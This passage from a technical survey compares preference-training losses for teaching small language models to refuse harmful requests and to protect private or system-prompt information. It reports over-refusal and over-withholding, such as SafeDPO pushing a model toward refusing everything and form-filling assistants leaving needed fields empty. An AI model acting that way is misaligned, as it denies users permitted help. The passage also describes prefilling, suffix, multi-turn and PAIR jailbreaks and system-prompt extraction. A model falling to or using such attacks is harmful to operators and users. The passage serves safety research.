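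Throughout training, CompassDPO reduces the highest losses in each batch towards the batch's 70th percentile. After 30% of the training steps, it also selects the pairs with the most negative margins and mixes in the loss they would have if their answers were swapped. The swapped losses can make up at most 30% of the batch. When Liu and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, Pythia's harmful output was 69% with DPO, 32% with Dr.DPO and 22% with CompassDPO.

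This treatment of badly ordered pairs could increase over-refusal. If most of the data concerns harmful requests, the model may also start refusing the minority of prompts that are harmless, which would turn the margins of those pairs negative. These pairs help limit over-refusal, but CompassDPO would treat them as mistakes and train the model to refuse. The experiment does not test this directly, since its pairs ranked answers by safety alone. However, Llama-3.2-3B over-refused more when Liu and colleagues removed the high-loss contributions completely instead of shrinking them, which is consistent with this concern.

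Every aligned version of Llama-3.2-3B refused many of the hard but harmless prompts in OR-Bench. CompassDPO produced less harmful output than plain DPO but refused more of these harmless prompts, though fewer than Dr.DPO did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that over-refusal remains a limitation.

### Learning from single answers

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), from Ethayarajh and colleagues, needs no pairs. Each training answer is simply labelled good or bad, and the loss for one answer is

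good: λ_good · [ 1 − σ( β(g − z) ) ]

bad: λ_bad · [ 1 − σ( β(z − g) ) ]

Here g is the change in that answer's log-probability, and z is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. The developer can use the two λ values to weight good and bad examples differently.

This is useful for refusal training. If a user complains about a needless refusal, the developer can add it as a bad example without writing a better answer. If a harmful prompt has two acceptable refusals, the developer can label both as good, so training does not penalise either. This would avoid the effect seen in Gemma-2B-IT, where training on pairs of refusals made the model refuse less, unless the developer converts old pairs by labelling every rejected answer as bad.

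However, KTO may be slow to correct strong over-refusal. Its push on an answer is greatest when g = z and shrinks as g moves away from z in either direction. If training raises the log-probability of refusing a harmless prompt by 30 more than z, then with β = 0.1, KTO's push against that refusal is 0.05, compared with 0.25 at g = z. In DPO, the push on a pair rises from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.95 at a margin of −30. Liu and colleagues did not include KTO in their comparison, so these effects are predictions from the formula.

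### Dropping the reference model

The reference model takes up memory, and it also makes the margin hard to interpret, since a harmful answer can remain more probable than the refusal even when the margin is large. SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen, compares the answers' current probabilities instead. Let s be an answer's log-probability divided by its length. The SimPO loss is

L = −log σ( βs_w − βs_l − γ )

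where γ is the lead that the chosen answer should have. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), from Hong, Lee and Thorne, adds a comparison of this kind to the SFT loss:

L = −s_w − λ log σ( log[ P_w / (1 − P_w) ] − log[ P_l / (1 − P_l) ] )

where P = e^s is the typical probability of a word in the answer.

Both losses keep pushing strongly on a pair while the harmful answer is more probable per word. This could have helped in the Portuguese DPO run if it failed because the harmful answers stayed more probable than the refusals. It would not help if the problem was the low probability of the refusal's first word. For example, suppose a 20-word refusal has a first word with a probability of 0.1% and 19 others with 99% each. The geometric mean of its word probabilities is 70%. A long harmful answer with 60% per word would count as less probable, even though the model begins the refusal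 only once in a thousand times.

ORPO's SFT term directly raises the probability of the chosen refusals, which makes displacement unlikely. The weight λ on its odds-ratio term is usually small, so refusal and over-refusal should end up close to what SFT on the same chosen answers would produce. SimPO has no SFT term and no reference model to limit drift, so it can still lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer.

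Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SimPO and CPO in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*. CPO is closely related to ORPO, and both combine an SFT term with a comparison that needs no reference model. The three models tested have 7 billion parameters each, above the small range. The table shows the share of safe replies to StrongReject, a set of harmful requests.

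| Training | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 47.1% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 84.0% | 70.3% | 78.9% |
| CPO | 83.7% | 51.4% | 70.8% |
| SimPO | 78.9% | 61.1% | 73.6% |

DPO was safest in all three models, though only narrowly in Qwen2. The gap was much wider on PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Mistral stayed safe on 72% of 50 requests after DPO but only 12% after SimPO, compared with 32% before any training. The researchers used the same learning rate for every method on a given model, which may have disadvantaged some methods. They also used only the unsafe half of XSTest, so the comparison does not measure over-refusal.

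### Controlling the two answers separately

Anchored preference optimisation (APO), from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, controls whether the chosen answer rises or falls. It has two versions:

APO-zero: L = −σ(βg_w) + σ(βg_l)

APO-down: L = σ(βg_w) − σ( β(g_w − g_l) )

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits cases where the chosen answers are better than what the model would write itself. APO-down lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected one's more. It suits cases where the model already writes better answers than the chosen ones.

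The difference from DPO appears only after some training. At the first step, APO-zero pushes in exactly the same direction as DPO. Suppose that displacement has then lowered the log-probability of a refusal by 2 and that of the harmful answer by 35. With β = 0.1, the next step has these strengths, leaving out a common factor of β:

| Loss | Push on the refusal | Push on the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
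| DPO | Up, 0.04 | Down, 0.04 |
| APO-zero | Up, 0.25 | Down, 0.03 |
| APO-down | Down, 0.21 | Down, 0.03 |

APO-zero now barely lowers the probability of the harmful answer and mainly restores that of the refusal. DPO barely changes either. IPO would make the refusal less likely and the harmful answer more likely, because the margin of 33 is far above its target. APO-zero therefore looks like the better choice for teaching refusals, while APO-down could teach the model to stop refusing.

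Halloran (2025), in *MCP Safety Training*, tested ten losses, including both versions, on Llama-3.2-1B. The model could read and change files through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, and had to refuse malicious requests that sounded friendly and contained no alarming words. For about 1,000 of these requests, the chosen answer was a fixed refusal and the rejected answer carried out the attack. For about 1,000 ordinary requests, the chosen answer was the correct tool use and the rejected answer was the opposite action.

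Standard DPO had the highest strict refusal rate, at 23.9%, on average 2.1 times the rate of the other losses. A request counts towards this rate only if the model refuses it in all ten sampled replies. This strict count can turn a modest difference in behaviour into a twofold lead. If a model refused every malicious request with the same probability p in each reply, its strict rate would be p^10, so a rate of 23.9% would correspond to p = 87% and a rate of 11% to p = 80%. These are not estimates of the real rates, because requests differ in difficulty.

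The result is still evidence against expecting much from APO-zero in a small model. Halloran's results also conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that rDPO beat DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, whereas it did worse than DPO in Halloran's study. The two studies used different data and training lengths, and Halloran apparently did not tune the settings for each loss. Halloran reports that models accepted nearly all ordinary tool requests after standard DPO, but does not give this rate for each loss. Ordinary requests are also an easy test of over-refusal, since they were not written to resemble attacks.

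Balanced DPO (B-DPO), the method that Zhao, Wang and colleagues propose, gives the two answers separate weights:

L = −log σ( β( λ_w g_w − λ_l g_l ) )

The weights depend on how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about the words of each answer, a quantity I that they call mutual information:

λ_w = 2·I_l^α / ( I_w^α + I_l^α ), λ_l = 2·I_w^α / ( I_w^α + I_l^α )

A further factor keeps the overall gradient about the same size as in DPO. The answer that fits the prompt more predictably gets the smaller weight, to stop the model from overfitting to it. When α = 1.5, as in the main experiments, and I_w is twice I_l, the chosen answer gets a weight of 0.52 and the rejected one gets 1.48.

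For harmful prompts, the safe answer usually had the higher I, so B-DPO tends to raise the probability of refusals less than DPO does and to lower the probability of harmful answers more. This would be risky if both answers in a pair were refusals, because the updates to the content they share would no longer cancel and training could make that content less likely. The researchers avoided such pairs by always pairing a safe answer with an unsafe one for harmful prompts.

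Compared with DPO, B-DPO raised the share of safe replies on StrongReject from 84.0% to 92.0% in Qwen2, from 70.3% to 73.5% in Mistral, and from 78.9% to 85.6% in Vicuna. Without an over-refusal rate, these results don't show how much of the gain came from refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

### Separating safety from helpfulness

A single preference label can hide a conflict, because an answer with working instructions for a crime may be both the more helpful and the more harmful of the two. One response is to maximise helpfulness under a limit on harm:

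maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ), subject to E[ c(x, y) ] ≤ C

Constrained DPO, which Liu, Sun and Zheng proposed in 2024, scores each answer as r − λc, where r is the reward for helpfulness, c is a cost that measures harm, and λ is the weight given to that cost. It ranks answers by this score and trains on the rankings with DPO. It then raises λ if the model's average cost is above the permitted level C, lowers λ if it is below C, and repeats. This avoids reinforcement learning but still needs models that score reward and cost.

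An average limit also permits some harmful answers as long as the others are harmless enough. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, impose the limit on every answer instead. They treat any unsafe answer as having a reward of minus infinity, so the best possible model never gives one. A safe answer must then always beat an unsafe one, which leads to a simple rule for the training pairs:

- If the preferred answer is safe, keep the pair.
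- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

The loss adds a safety margin Δ to DPO:

L = −log σ( βm − (h_l − h_w)Δ )

The safety indicator h is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. Δ therefore has an effect only when the chosen answer is safe and the rejected one is not.

### One SafeDPO update

Suppose a user asks how to empty a stranger's bank account. One answer gives instructions and the other declines, and a rater judging only helpfulness preferred the instructions. With β = 0.1 and Δ = 10, the values in the main experiments, an update works as follows:

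1. The safety labels mark the instructions as unsafe and the refusal as safe, so the program swaps the pair and the refusal becomes the chosen answer.
2. The program computes the log-probability of each answer under the model and the reference model. At the start these are equal, so m = 0.
3. The indicators are now h_w = 0 and h_l = 1, which makes the loss −log σ(−10), or about 10. In DPO it would be 0.69.
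4. The gradient has a weight of σ(Δ − βm), which is almost exactly 1, compared with 0.5 in DPO. The optimiser changes the parameters to raise the log-probability of the refusal and lower that of the instructions.
5. The weight stays high on later passes. At a margin of 50, it is 0.99, while DPO's weight has dropped to 0.007. It falls to one half only at a margin of 100.

Kim and colleagues prove that Δ does not change the best possible model, because that model already gives unsafe answers zero probability. Their proof assumes that the model can set its probabilities freely for every prompt. Suppose instead that the model cannot tell prompts apart, and that half of the pairs concern harmful requests while the other half prefer a helpful answer to a needless refusal. Under DPO, the model would not shift towards refusing. Under SafeDPO, the helpful answer and the needless refusal both count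 as safe, so Δ strengthens only the pairs about harmful requests. The loss is then lowest when the log-odds of refusal rise by Δ/(2β) = 50, which makes the model refuse everything.

This is an extreme case, but the direction agrees with the results on XSTest. Kim and colleagues tested these versions of a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Over-refusal | Harmless replies to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
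| DPO, helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| Same, without pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 4% | 81.5% |
| SACPO, a stepwise constrained method | 2.4% | 86% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO is more ready to refuse in general than SACPO, which explains most of the difference between them. Its over-refusal rate is higher by about 1.75 in log-odds. Raising SACPO's 86% rate of harmless replies by the same log-odds would give 97%, or about five harmful replies to the 200 unsafe prompts. SafeDPO gave none, so it may also be slightly better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones.

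The swap matters most when raters have preferred harmful answers. If the refusal is already the preferred response to every harmful request, there is nothing to swap, and SafeDPO is mostly DPO with Δ added. Zhao, Wang and colleagues prepared their data this way. In their tests, SafeDPO improved on DPO by only about 2 percentage points on StrongReject in each of three models, and it did worse than DPO against PAIR in two of them.

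Δ had a larger effect in Kim and colleagues' own experiments. On their main test, adding Δ = 10 to DPO with harmlessness labels raised the share of harmless replies from 76.8% to 93.9%, close to SafeDPO's 97.2%. This 17-point gain is large, although Kim and colleagues call the improvements from Δ modest. Setting Δ to 50 made the answers less helpful, probably because the push against unsafe answers then hardly ever weakens.

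SafeDPO also worked on small models, judged by harmful output. After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave harmless replies to 96.4% of the test prompts and Qwen2.5-3B to 95.5%. Kim and colleagues report neither over-refusal nor a plain DPO run at these sizes, so it is unknown whether the safety gain in small models increased over-refusal compared with plain DPO. SafeDPO also keeps training pairs in which both answers are safe, including pairs of two refusals, so it does not remove the cause of the drop in refusals in Gemma-2B-IT.

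### Refusing partway through a harmful answer

In a prefilling attack, a user who controls the model's software writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The attack works because most training examples show refusals only at the beginning of a reply.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, train against this with a loss in two parts, which they call DOOR:

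L = −log π( y_w | x, first k words of y_l ) − (2/β) · log σ( −βg_l )

The first part gives the model a harmful request followed by a random number of words from a harmful answer, and trains it to refuse from there. For example, after "Step 1:" and the start of some instructions, the correct continuation is an apology and a refusal. The second part, a form of unlearning, makes the complete harmful answer less probable than it was in the reference model. Its effect on training weakens as that answer becomes less probable.

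The two parts do not share a weight, so training keeps pushing the model towards refusing even after the harmful answer has become very unlikely. This directly addresses the displacement seen with DPO in the experiments, where DPO reduced attack success but made refusals after a harmful opening less probable than in the original model. To preserve usefulness, the researchers add an SFT loss on ordinary instructions, with 80% of the total weight.

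A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the words that matter most for a refusal, such as "cannot". It finds these by checking which words a DPO-trained model makes much more probable than the reference model does. The results for Gemma-2-2B, after ten epochs, were:

| Training | Prefilling attack success | Adversarial suffix | Multi-turn attack | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
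| None | 34.6% | 19.0% | 55.4% | 42.2% |
| DPO | 6.0% | 14.8% | 44.6% | 43.8% |
| SFT with harmful openings | 1.0% | 15.6% | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| DOOR | 0.9% | 10.6% | 52.5% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 10.3% | 34.7% | 44.0% |

The suffix attack adds a computer-generated string to the request, and the multi-turn attack approaches the harmful topic gradually over a conversation. SFT with harmful openings did nearly as well as DOOR against prefilling attacks, so unlearning added almost nothing there, though it seems to have helped against suffix attacks. Against multi-turn attacks, DOOR did worse than DPO, and only W-DOOR gave a large improvement.

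The last column is hard to interpret. Zhao, Cai and colleagues describe it as refusals of harmless questions, and an over-refusal rate of 42% before training would be very high. But all the values are close to 44%, the share of unsafe prompts in the complete XSTest. If the count covered all 450 prompts, a model that refused nearly all the unsafe prompts and few of the safe ones could have a rate near 44%. The researchers also report that over-refusal in Gemma tended to fall during longer training while robustness improved, plausibly because ordinary instructions make up a large share of the loss and keep training the model to help.

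### A separate term for usefulness

*SaLT-DPO*, a method for models that write out their reasoning before answering, also includes a separate term for usefulness. Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Beyond Safe Answers* after finding that a safe answer can follow unsafe reasoning. This happened in 25.2% of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's replies to StrongReject.

For each harmful prompt, they sampled five replies and had a larger model score the reasoning and the answer separately from 1 to 5. The loss turns the scores into target shares:

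p_i = exp( score_i / τ ) / Σ_j exp( score_j / τ )

It then compares these with the shares that the model gives the five replies, based on how much each reply's log-probability per word has changed since training began. It makes this comparison separately for the reasoning, the answer and the whole reply, which receives the lower of its two scores.

This loss gives two equally safe refusals equal targets, so it does not train the model against one of them for a small difference in wording. The targets are still close to all or nothing when scores differ. With τ = 0.25, a reply that scores one point higher gets a share 55 times as large. To match that ratio at the chosen β of 0.5, the higher-scoring reply would have to gain 8 more in log-probability per word than the other. This change is so large that the push towards safe replies hardly fades during training.

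The usefulness term counters this by penalising the KL divergence between the reference model and the model in training at each word of stored answers to harmless prompts. Yun and colleagues report that, in their ablation, this term reduced over-refusal and helped preserve reasoning ability, while the reasoning and joint terms contributed to safety. Training with the full method still made models somewhat less willing to answer harmless prompts. All three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

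The term can only preserve what the reference model already does. If that model refuses a harmless prompt, staying close to it preserves the refusal. The SFT term in DOOR does not have this limit, because it trains on helpful answers whether or not the reference model would have given them.

### What the comparisons leave out

None of these studies reports a disclosure leak rate, though some mention privacy in their instructions to judges. Kim and colleagues list privacy violations among 14 kinds of harm, and Liu and colleagues tell their judge to consider privacy protection when it compares two replies, but both combine leaks with other harms. Yun and colleagues name the exposure of sensitive information in reasoning as a risk, but their tests cover harmful content.

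This gap matters because a method that reduces harmful output could increase leaks. Suppose one answer reveals another customer's account number and the other withholds it. A rater judging helpfulness may prefer the first, and a classifier for harmful content may mark both as safe. SafeDPO would then keep the pair unchanged and train the model to reveal the number. To prevent this, the safety indicator has to count leaks as unsafe.

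The studies did not test for training-data leaks either, so they give no evidence on whether a limited margin, as in IPO, also limits memorisation. The table lists what they did measure. It omits KTO and ORPO because none of these comparisons included them.

| Method | Change to the DPO loss | Model sizes tested | Rates reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Sets a target for the margin | 2.8 to 8 billion | Harmful output |
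| SimPO | Drops the reference model and divides by length | 7 billion | Harmful output |
| APO | Controls whether the chosen answer rises or falls | 1 billion | Refusal of malicious tool requests |
| CompassDPO | Partly reverses badly ordered pairs and shrinks high losses | 2.8 to 8 billion | Harmful output; over-refusal at 3 billion |
| B-DPO | Weights the two answers separately | 7 billion | Harmful output |
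| SafeDPO | Swaps or discards unsafe preferred answers and adds Δ | 1.5 to 13 billion | Harmful output; over-refusal at 7 billion |
| DOOR and W-DOOR | Replace the margin with refusal training and unlearning | 2 and 8 billion | Attack success; refusals on XSTest |
| SaLT-DPO | Ranks several replies by the safety of reasoning and answer, and adds a usefulness term | 7 and 8 billion | Unsafe reasoning and answers; compliance with harmless prompts |

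## Leaks of what the model was told in a conversation

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not teach it to protect confidential information, because a request for that information may be polite and ordinary. In the care-home example, the night nurse and Mr Costa's employer could ask about his insulin in the same words. The model has to use the rest of the conversation or its system prompt to determine who is asking and what they are entitled to know.

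The distinction is probably hard to learn from preference pairs because two privacy prompts can differ in a single line and need opposite answers. Their gradients may therefore be very similar, and a refusal learned on one would then spread to the other. This is an inference from the measurements on toxic-looking prompts, which did not cover privacy.

Contextual integrity offers a rule for such cases: a flow of information is appropriate if at least one norm allows it and none forbids it (as summarised in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2024). The purpose matters as well as the people involved. For example, a restaurant needs different details for a table booking than for a takeaway order. The norms are those of society at large, which may differ from what a particular user prefers.

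### Leakage after general preference training

The best-known evidence that preference training can increase disclosure leaks comes from a fairly old paper, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024). They trained four base models (Pythia with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B) using about 100,000 preference pairs from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They first trained each model on the chosen answers with SFT, then trained one copy of the result with DPO and another with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model.

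The privacy test had 1,800 prompts, 100 for each of 18 kinds of personal data. In one example, the system prompt states that phone numbers are private and that the model should not reveal them. The user then lists four people with their numbers and asks for one of them, and the model gives it. The table shows how the results of this test and the other measures changed, averaged over the models.

| Measure | Change from the base model | Where it changed |
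|---|---|---|
| Privacy leakage | Up 12% | Mostly in PPO or DPO |
| Toxicity of text continuations | Negligible | Slightly up in SFT, then down |
| Failure to recognise wrongdoing | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | In both stages |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Up 150% | Mostly in SFT |
| Accuracy on factual questions | Down 25% | Mostly in SFT |

The 12% is probably a relative increase. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju report a 31% improvement in recognising wrongdoing, and the fall from 56.8% to an average of 39.3% is 31% only in relative terms. A 12% relative increase would raise a leak rate of 50% to 56%.

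A developer who tested these models only for toxic language would have missed the increase in leaks. But the study measured toxicity as offensive wording in a model's continuation of a text, not as answering harmful requests, so it does not show how leakage changes with the rate of refusals or harmful output.

The study also gives little information about the effect of model size. The researchers plot leakage for each model without listing the values, and they used very different learning rates. For DPO, the rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the smallest Pythia model and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest, 50 times lower, so even a clear difference in leakage between the two could come from the training settings.

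### Does helpfulness training explain the leaks?

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that training on helpfulness pairs makes a model more likely to comply with the latest request without improving its understanding of why privacy matters. This is plausible, because DPO on helpfulness pairs sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests in experiments by Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, and a model that refuses less in general will probably also give out more phone numbers.

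It is harder to explain why most of the increase in leakage came after SFT. The helpful answers were already in the SFT data, so compliance should have started to rise then. DPO adds rejected answers. If many of those in the helpfulness pairs were refusals or evasions, DPO would train the model directly against declining, which SFT does not do. This would fit both the compliance explanation and the timing, but confirming it would require counting the refusals and evasions among those rejected answers.

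The researchers also tried to trace the changes back to individual training examples. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's loss on a test example would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. For each training stage, they compared the model's replies before and after, and estimated which examples had pushed it towards the later replies. They then picked out some conversations they expected to do damage, and the estimates mostly agreed.

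This is weak support for the explanation, because it rests on examples chosen by hand. Retraining without the helpfulness pairs would be a more direct test, but the researchers used influence functions to avoid retraining. The estimates are also rough, because they use a rank-4 approximation of the full change in the weights and, for PPO, describe the reward model instead of the language model. The overall score for a stage is an average divided by the largest individual score, so a single extreme example can make it small.

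The paper itself raises a rival explanation, that training narrows the range of replies a model gives. If the most likely reply is a leak, a narrower range would produce that leak more often. The researchers measured the narrowing by the perplexity of the models' own text:

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 7.10 | 6.32 | 6.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.78 | 6.64 | 6.40 |
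| Pythia-6.9B | 6.55 | 6.08 | 6.02 |
| Llama-7B | 6.38 | 6.10 | 5.94 |

In three of the four models, most of the narrowing happened during SFT, whereas the leaks mostly came afterwards. Narrowing is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the leaks, though it may have made them worse. These figures come from the toxicity prompts, so the pattern could differ on the privacy prompts.

The leak rate could also rise because the trained models are better at answering questions. To leak a phone number, a model has to understand the question, find the right person in the list and copy the digits. A base model that rambles instead will leak less, for the same reason that it produces less harmful output. Counting refusals and evasive answers separately would show whether the trained models leak more because they refuse or evade less often, or because they are better at finding and copying the number.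 However, this explanation has the same timing problem, since SFT usually does a lot to make a base model answer the question.

The test's definition of a leak is also a problem. In the example, the person who asks for the number has just supplied it, so repeating it breaks the instruction in the system prompt but reveals nothing new. The test therefore measures whether a model obeys an instruction to keep a secret when the latest message contradicts it. A model could do badly on it and still recognise that an employer should not see a patient's medication.

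It is uncertain how far the result applies to current small models, which have usually been trained to follow instructions and trained on some system prompts. All four models were also trained on the same dataset, which was not designed to teach privacy. Preference pairs that do teach privacy could have the opposite effect, and Yang and colleagues later added such pairs to DPO.

A newer test of this type, in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), puts personal data about five people in the conversation and asks for one item. One version first shows the model three examples of such questions being answered, and another shows it three refusals. The test measures both refusal and leak rates, which helps to identify evasive answers. But it scores more refusals as better, which rewards withholding.

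### Withholding too much

An assistant that fills in forms shows the cost of withholding clearly, because each field should either contain a particular value or stay empty. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues define two rates for it:

utility = fields correctly filled / fields that should be filled

leakage = fields filled that should be empty / fields that should be empty

The researchers tested prompted models from Google and Mistral, all larger than the small range, on forms such as job applications and newsletter subscriptions.

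In one experiment, the prompt told the model that the user preferred to share much less data than needed, and to respect this even if it left the task unfinished. On a form for opening a bank account, leakage fell from 0.12 to 0, but utility fell from 1.00 to 0.33. With two-thirds of the form empty, the applicant would probably not get the account.

That form was one of 14. Across all 14, average leakage fell from 0.17 to 0.01 and average utility from 0.83 to 0.51. But for credit card, software job and medical school applications, the stricter prompt removed all leakage and utility stayed at 1.00. How much utility is lost by withholding information therefore depends on whether the model can tell which fields the form needs. The experiment used the judgements of a single rater, who had marked unusually few fields as necessary, so the exact figures would differ for other people.

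The same researchers compared several ways of making the decision. With Gemma 2 9B, a single prompt asking the model to fill in only necessary fields had no effect on privacy (leakage 1.00, utility 0.83). Asking the model separately whether each field was necessary reduced leakage to 0 and utility to 0.55. When the model was told to identify the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the context, and to reason step by step before deciding, leakage was 0.02 and utility 0.71. This last method prevented almost all the leaks while withholding less than the separate questions did, which suggests better judgement as well as greater caution.

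People also disagree about what an assistant should share. Eight raters judged which details each form needed, and the researchers called a detail necessary or unnecessary only if no rater took the opposite view. Even after they applied the relevant laws, about a quarter of the combinations of form and detail remained uncertain. Any preference pair built from one of these would train a model to take one side of the disagreement.

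### Keeping a system prompt secret

Protecting a system prompt is simpler in one respect, because usually no user is entitled to read it. Businesses put instructions and sometimes confidential details there, and users try to extract them. The model can also withhold too much, for example by refusing to explain what service it offers because the explanation is in its instructions.

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built training data from 1,850 system prompts that people had written for real assistants. A larger model listed the rules in each prompt and wrote user messages that either fitted the rules or conflicted with them. In one prompt, the assistant plays a duck in Baltimore's harbour and must keep its backstory secret unless the user gives an exact phrase. The assistant should respond in a friendly way to a user who asks the duck's name, but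 it should not reveal the secret to one who threatens to withhold breadcrumbs. By training on both kinds of message, the model can learn to distinguish between them.

Mu and colleagues collected data for both SFT and DPO, and found that realistic training data considerably improved how well models followed system prompts, although no method was reliable enough. One of their tests, TensorTrust, gives the model a secret access code and checks whether attackers can extract the code, whether they can get in without it, and whether a user who supplies the right code gets access. They average the three pass rates. A model that refuses every message would pass both attack checks and deny access to every legitimate user, but would still average 67%. Anyone using this test to choose a DPO model therefore needs the separate rates.

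An alternative to retraining the model is to rewrite its system prompt. *PSM* (2025) searches for a version that leaks as little as possible while keeping performance on normal requests above a fixed level. This requirement rules out the trivial solution of refusing everything.

### Training small models to share selectively

The clearest results for small models come from reinforcement learning. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* used 590 artificial training examples, each with a task, some information that the task requires and some that the model should withhold. The model reasons about what to share and then writes the message. Its reward is the share of the required items that it includes minus the share of the restricted items that it includes, or −1 if it doesn't follow the format. The training method, GRPO, samples several replies to each prompt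 and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

| Model | No restricted item revealed | All required items included | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.5% → 59.4% | 35.9% → 43.7% | 4.7% → 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2% → 57.8% | 53.1% → 51.6% | 12.5% → 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9% → 75.0% | 62.5% → 67.2% | 29.7% → 48.4% |

Both small models leaked much less after training, and their usefulness rose or stayed about the same. Before training, only one in eight of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's leak-free replies also contained everything the task required (last column), so the model mostly avoided leaks by saying too little. After training, the proportion was 45%. Part of this gain may come from learning to complete the task in the required format, since the test doesn't count failed replies separately. Both small models still revealed restricted information in over 40%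 of tasks after training.

The test set had only 73 examples, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. This also applies to an experiment that varied the reward weights for the 7-billion-parameter model. When required items had four times the weight of restricted ones, the model gave leak-free replies in 71.9% of tasks and complete information in 71.9%. Reversing the weights moved both rates in the expected direction, raising the leak-free rate to 82.8% and lowering the completeness rate to 68.8%. However, a two-to-one weighting in favour of required items beat the four-to-one weighting on both rates.

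On PrivacyLens, a separate test of assistants that send messages and use tools, the 7-billion-parameter model's leak rate among helpful responses fell from 52.4% to 33.9%, while its average helpfulness rose slightly, from 1.99 to 2.08 out of 3. The improvement therefore did not come from refusing more tasks. The paper does not report PrivacyLens results for the two small models.

Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, used DPO instead, with Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B among their four models. One copy of the model drafts a message, another checks it and a third revises it. They sampled several versions at each step, scored the final messages, and gave each earlier version the average score of the final messages that came from it. Versions that scored above a threshold became chosen answers, and the rest rejected ones.

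Their score depends on L, the share of sensitive items revealed, and H, the helpfulness of the message, both between 0 and 1:

if L = 0: b₂ + (1 − b₂)·H^c

if L > 0: −min( L^a + H^c + b₁, 1 )

Here a is below 1 and c is above 1. The example below uses b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 0.3, which is one of their settings, and a = 0.5 and c = 2 as illustrative values. The last column shows the reward each message would get in the GRPO experiment.

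| Message | PrivAct | GRPO experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task, reveals nothing sensitive | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Useless, reveals nothing sensitive | 0.3 | 0 |
| Does the task, reveals one of four sensitive items | −1.0 | 0.75 |
| Useless, reveals one of four sensitive items | −0.5 | −0.25 |

A useful message with a small leak scores much higher than a useless message in the GRPO experiment, but lowest of the four in PrivAct. PrivAct is therefore stricter about leaks, but it could also encourage withholding information. DPO makes the useless message more probable if the threshold is below 0.3, because the message then counts as a chosen answer, and trains against it if the threshold is above 0.3.

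Cheng and colleagues report that PrivAct balanced privacy and helpfulness better than prompting or a separate privacy filter in all four models. They retrained PrivAct with several reward settings, which probably gave it more chances to find a good balance than the methods it was compared with. In their detailed example, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model leaked information in 11.4% of replies after training, compared with 23.7% with the filter. Helpfulness was almost the same (86.3% after training and 86.9% with the filter).

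They also state that the trained models did better on ConfAIde, a test of reasoning about secrets, without further training. The results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen are less impressive, since learning to write discreet messages in one setting evidently did not carry over to every other. After training for the revising role, its error rate fell from 55% to 45% in meeting summaries, but stayed at 80% for lists of action items and hardly changed for keeping a secret in free conversation (72.0% and 72.3%).

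Models that write out their reasoning can also leak information there. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) found that most reasoning models did not follow instructions to replace personal data with placeholders while reasoning, and that removing the data made them significantly less useful. By contrast, *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) found that SFT improved the privacy scores of its weaker models with little loss of usefulness, while stronger models gained more from a good prompt. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) treats these leaks as a failure to follow instructions, and trains models to follow rules about their reasoning that are unrelated to privacy, such as reasoning in the voice of Jack Sparrow.

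### When the objective leaves leakage out

*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, August 2026) shows how leakage can rise when a developer optimises for other things. The experiment used a small local model that rewrites a user's question before sending it to a stronger model run by an outside company. The local model should remove personal details but keep enough information for a good answer. The researchers changed only the local model's prompts and trained no weights.

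An automatic search looked for prompts that led to good final answers and well-formed questions. It also rewarded k-anonymity, an estimate of how many people fit the details in the question. The search did not penalise leaks of names, addresses and other direct identifiers, which the researchers measured only afterwards.

| Local model | Answer quality (out of 100) | Identifiers leaked |
|---|---|---|
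| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 26.9 → 45.6 | 55.0% → 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.5 → 64.8 | 54.4% → 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.3 → 48.1 | 44.5% → 33.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2 → 67.4 | 29.1% → 11.0% |

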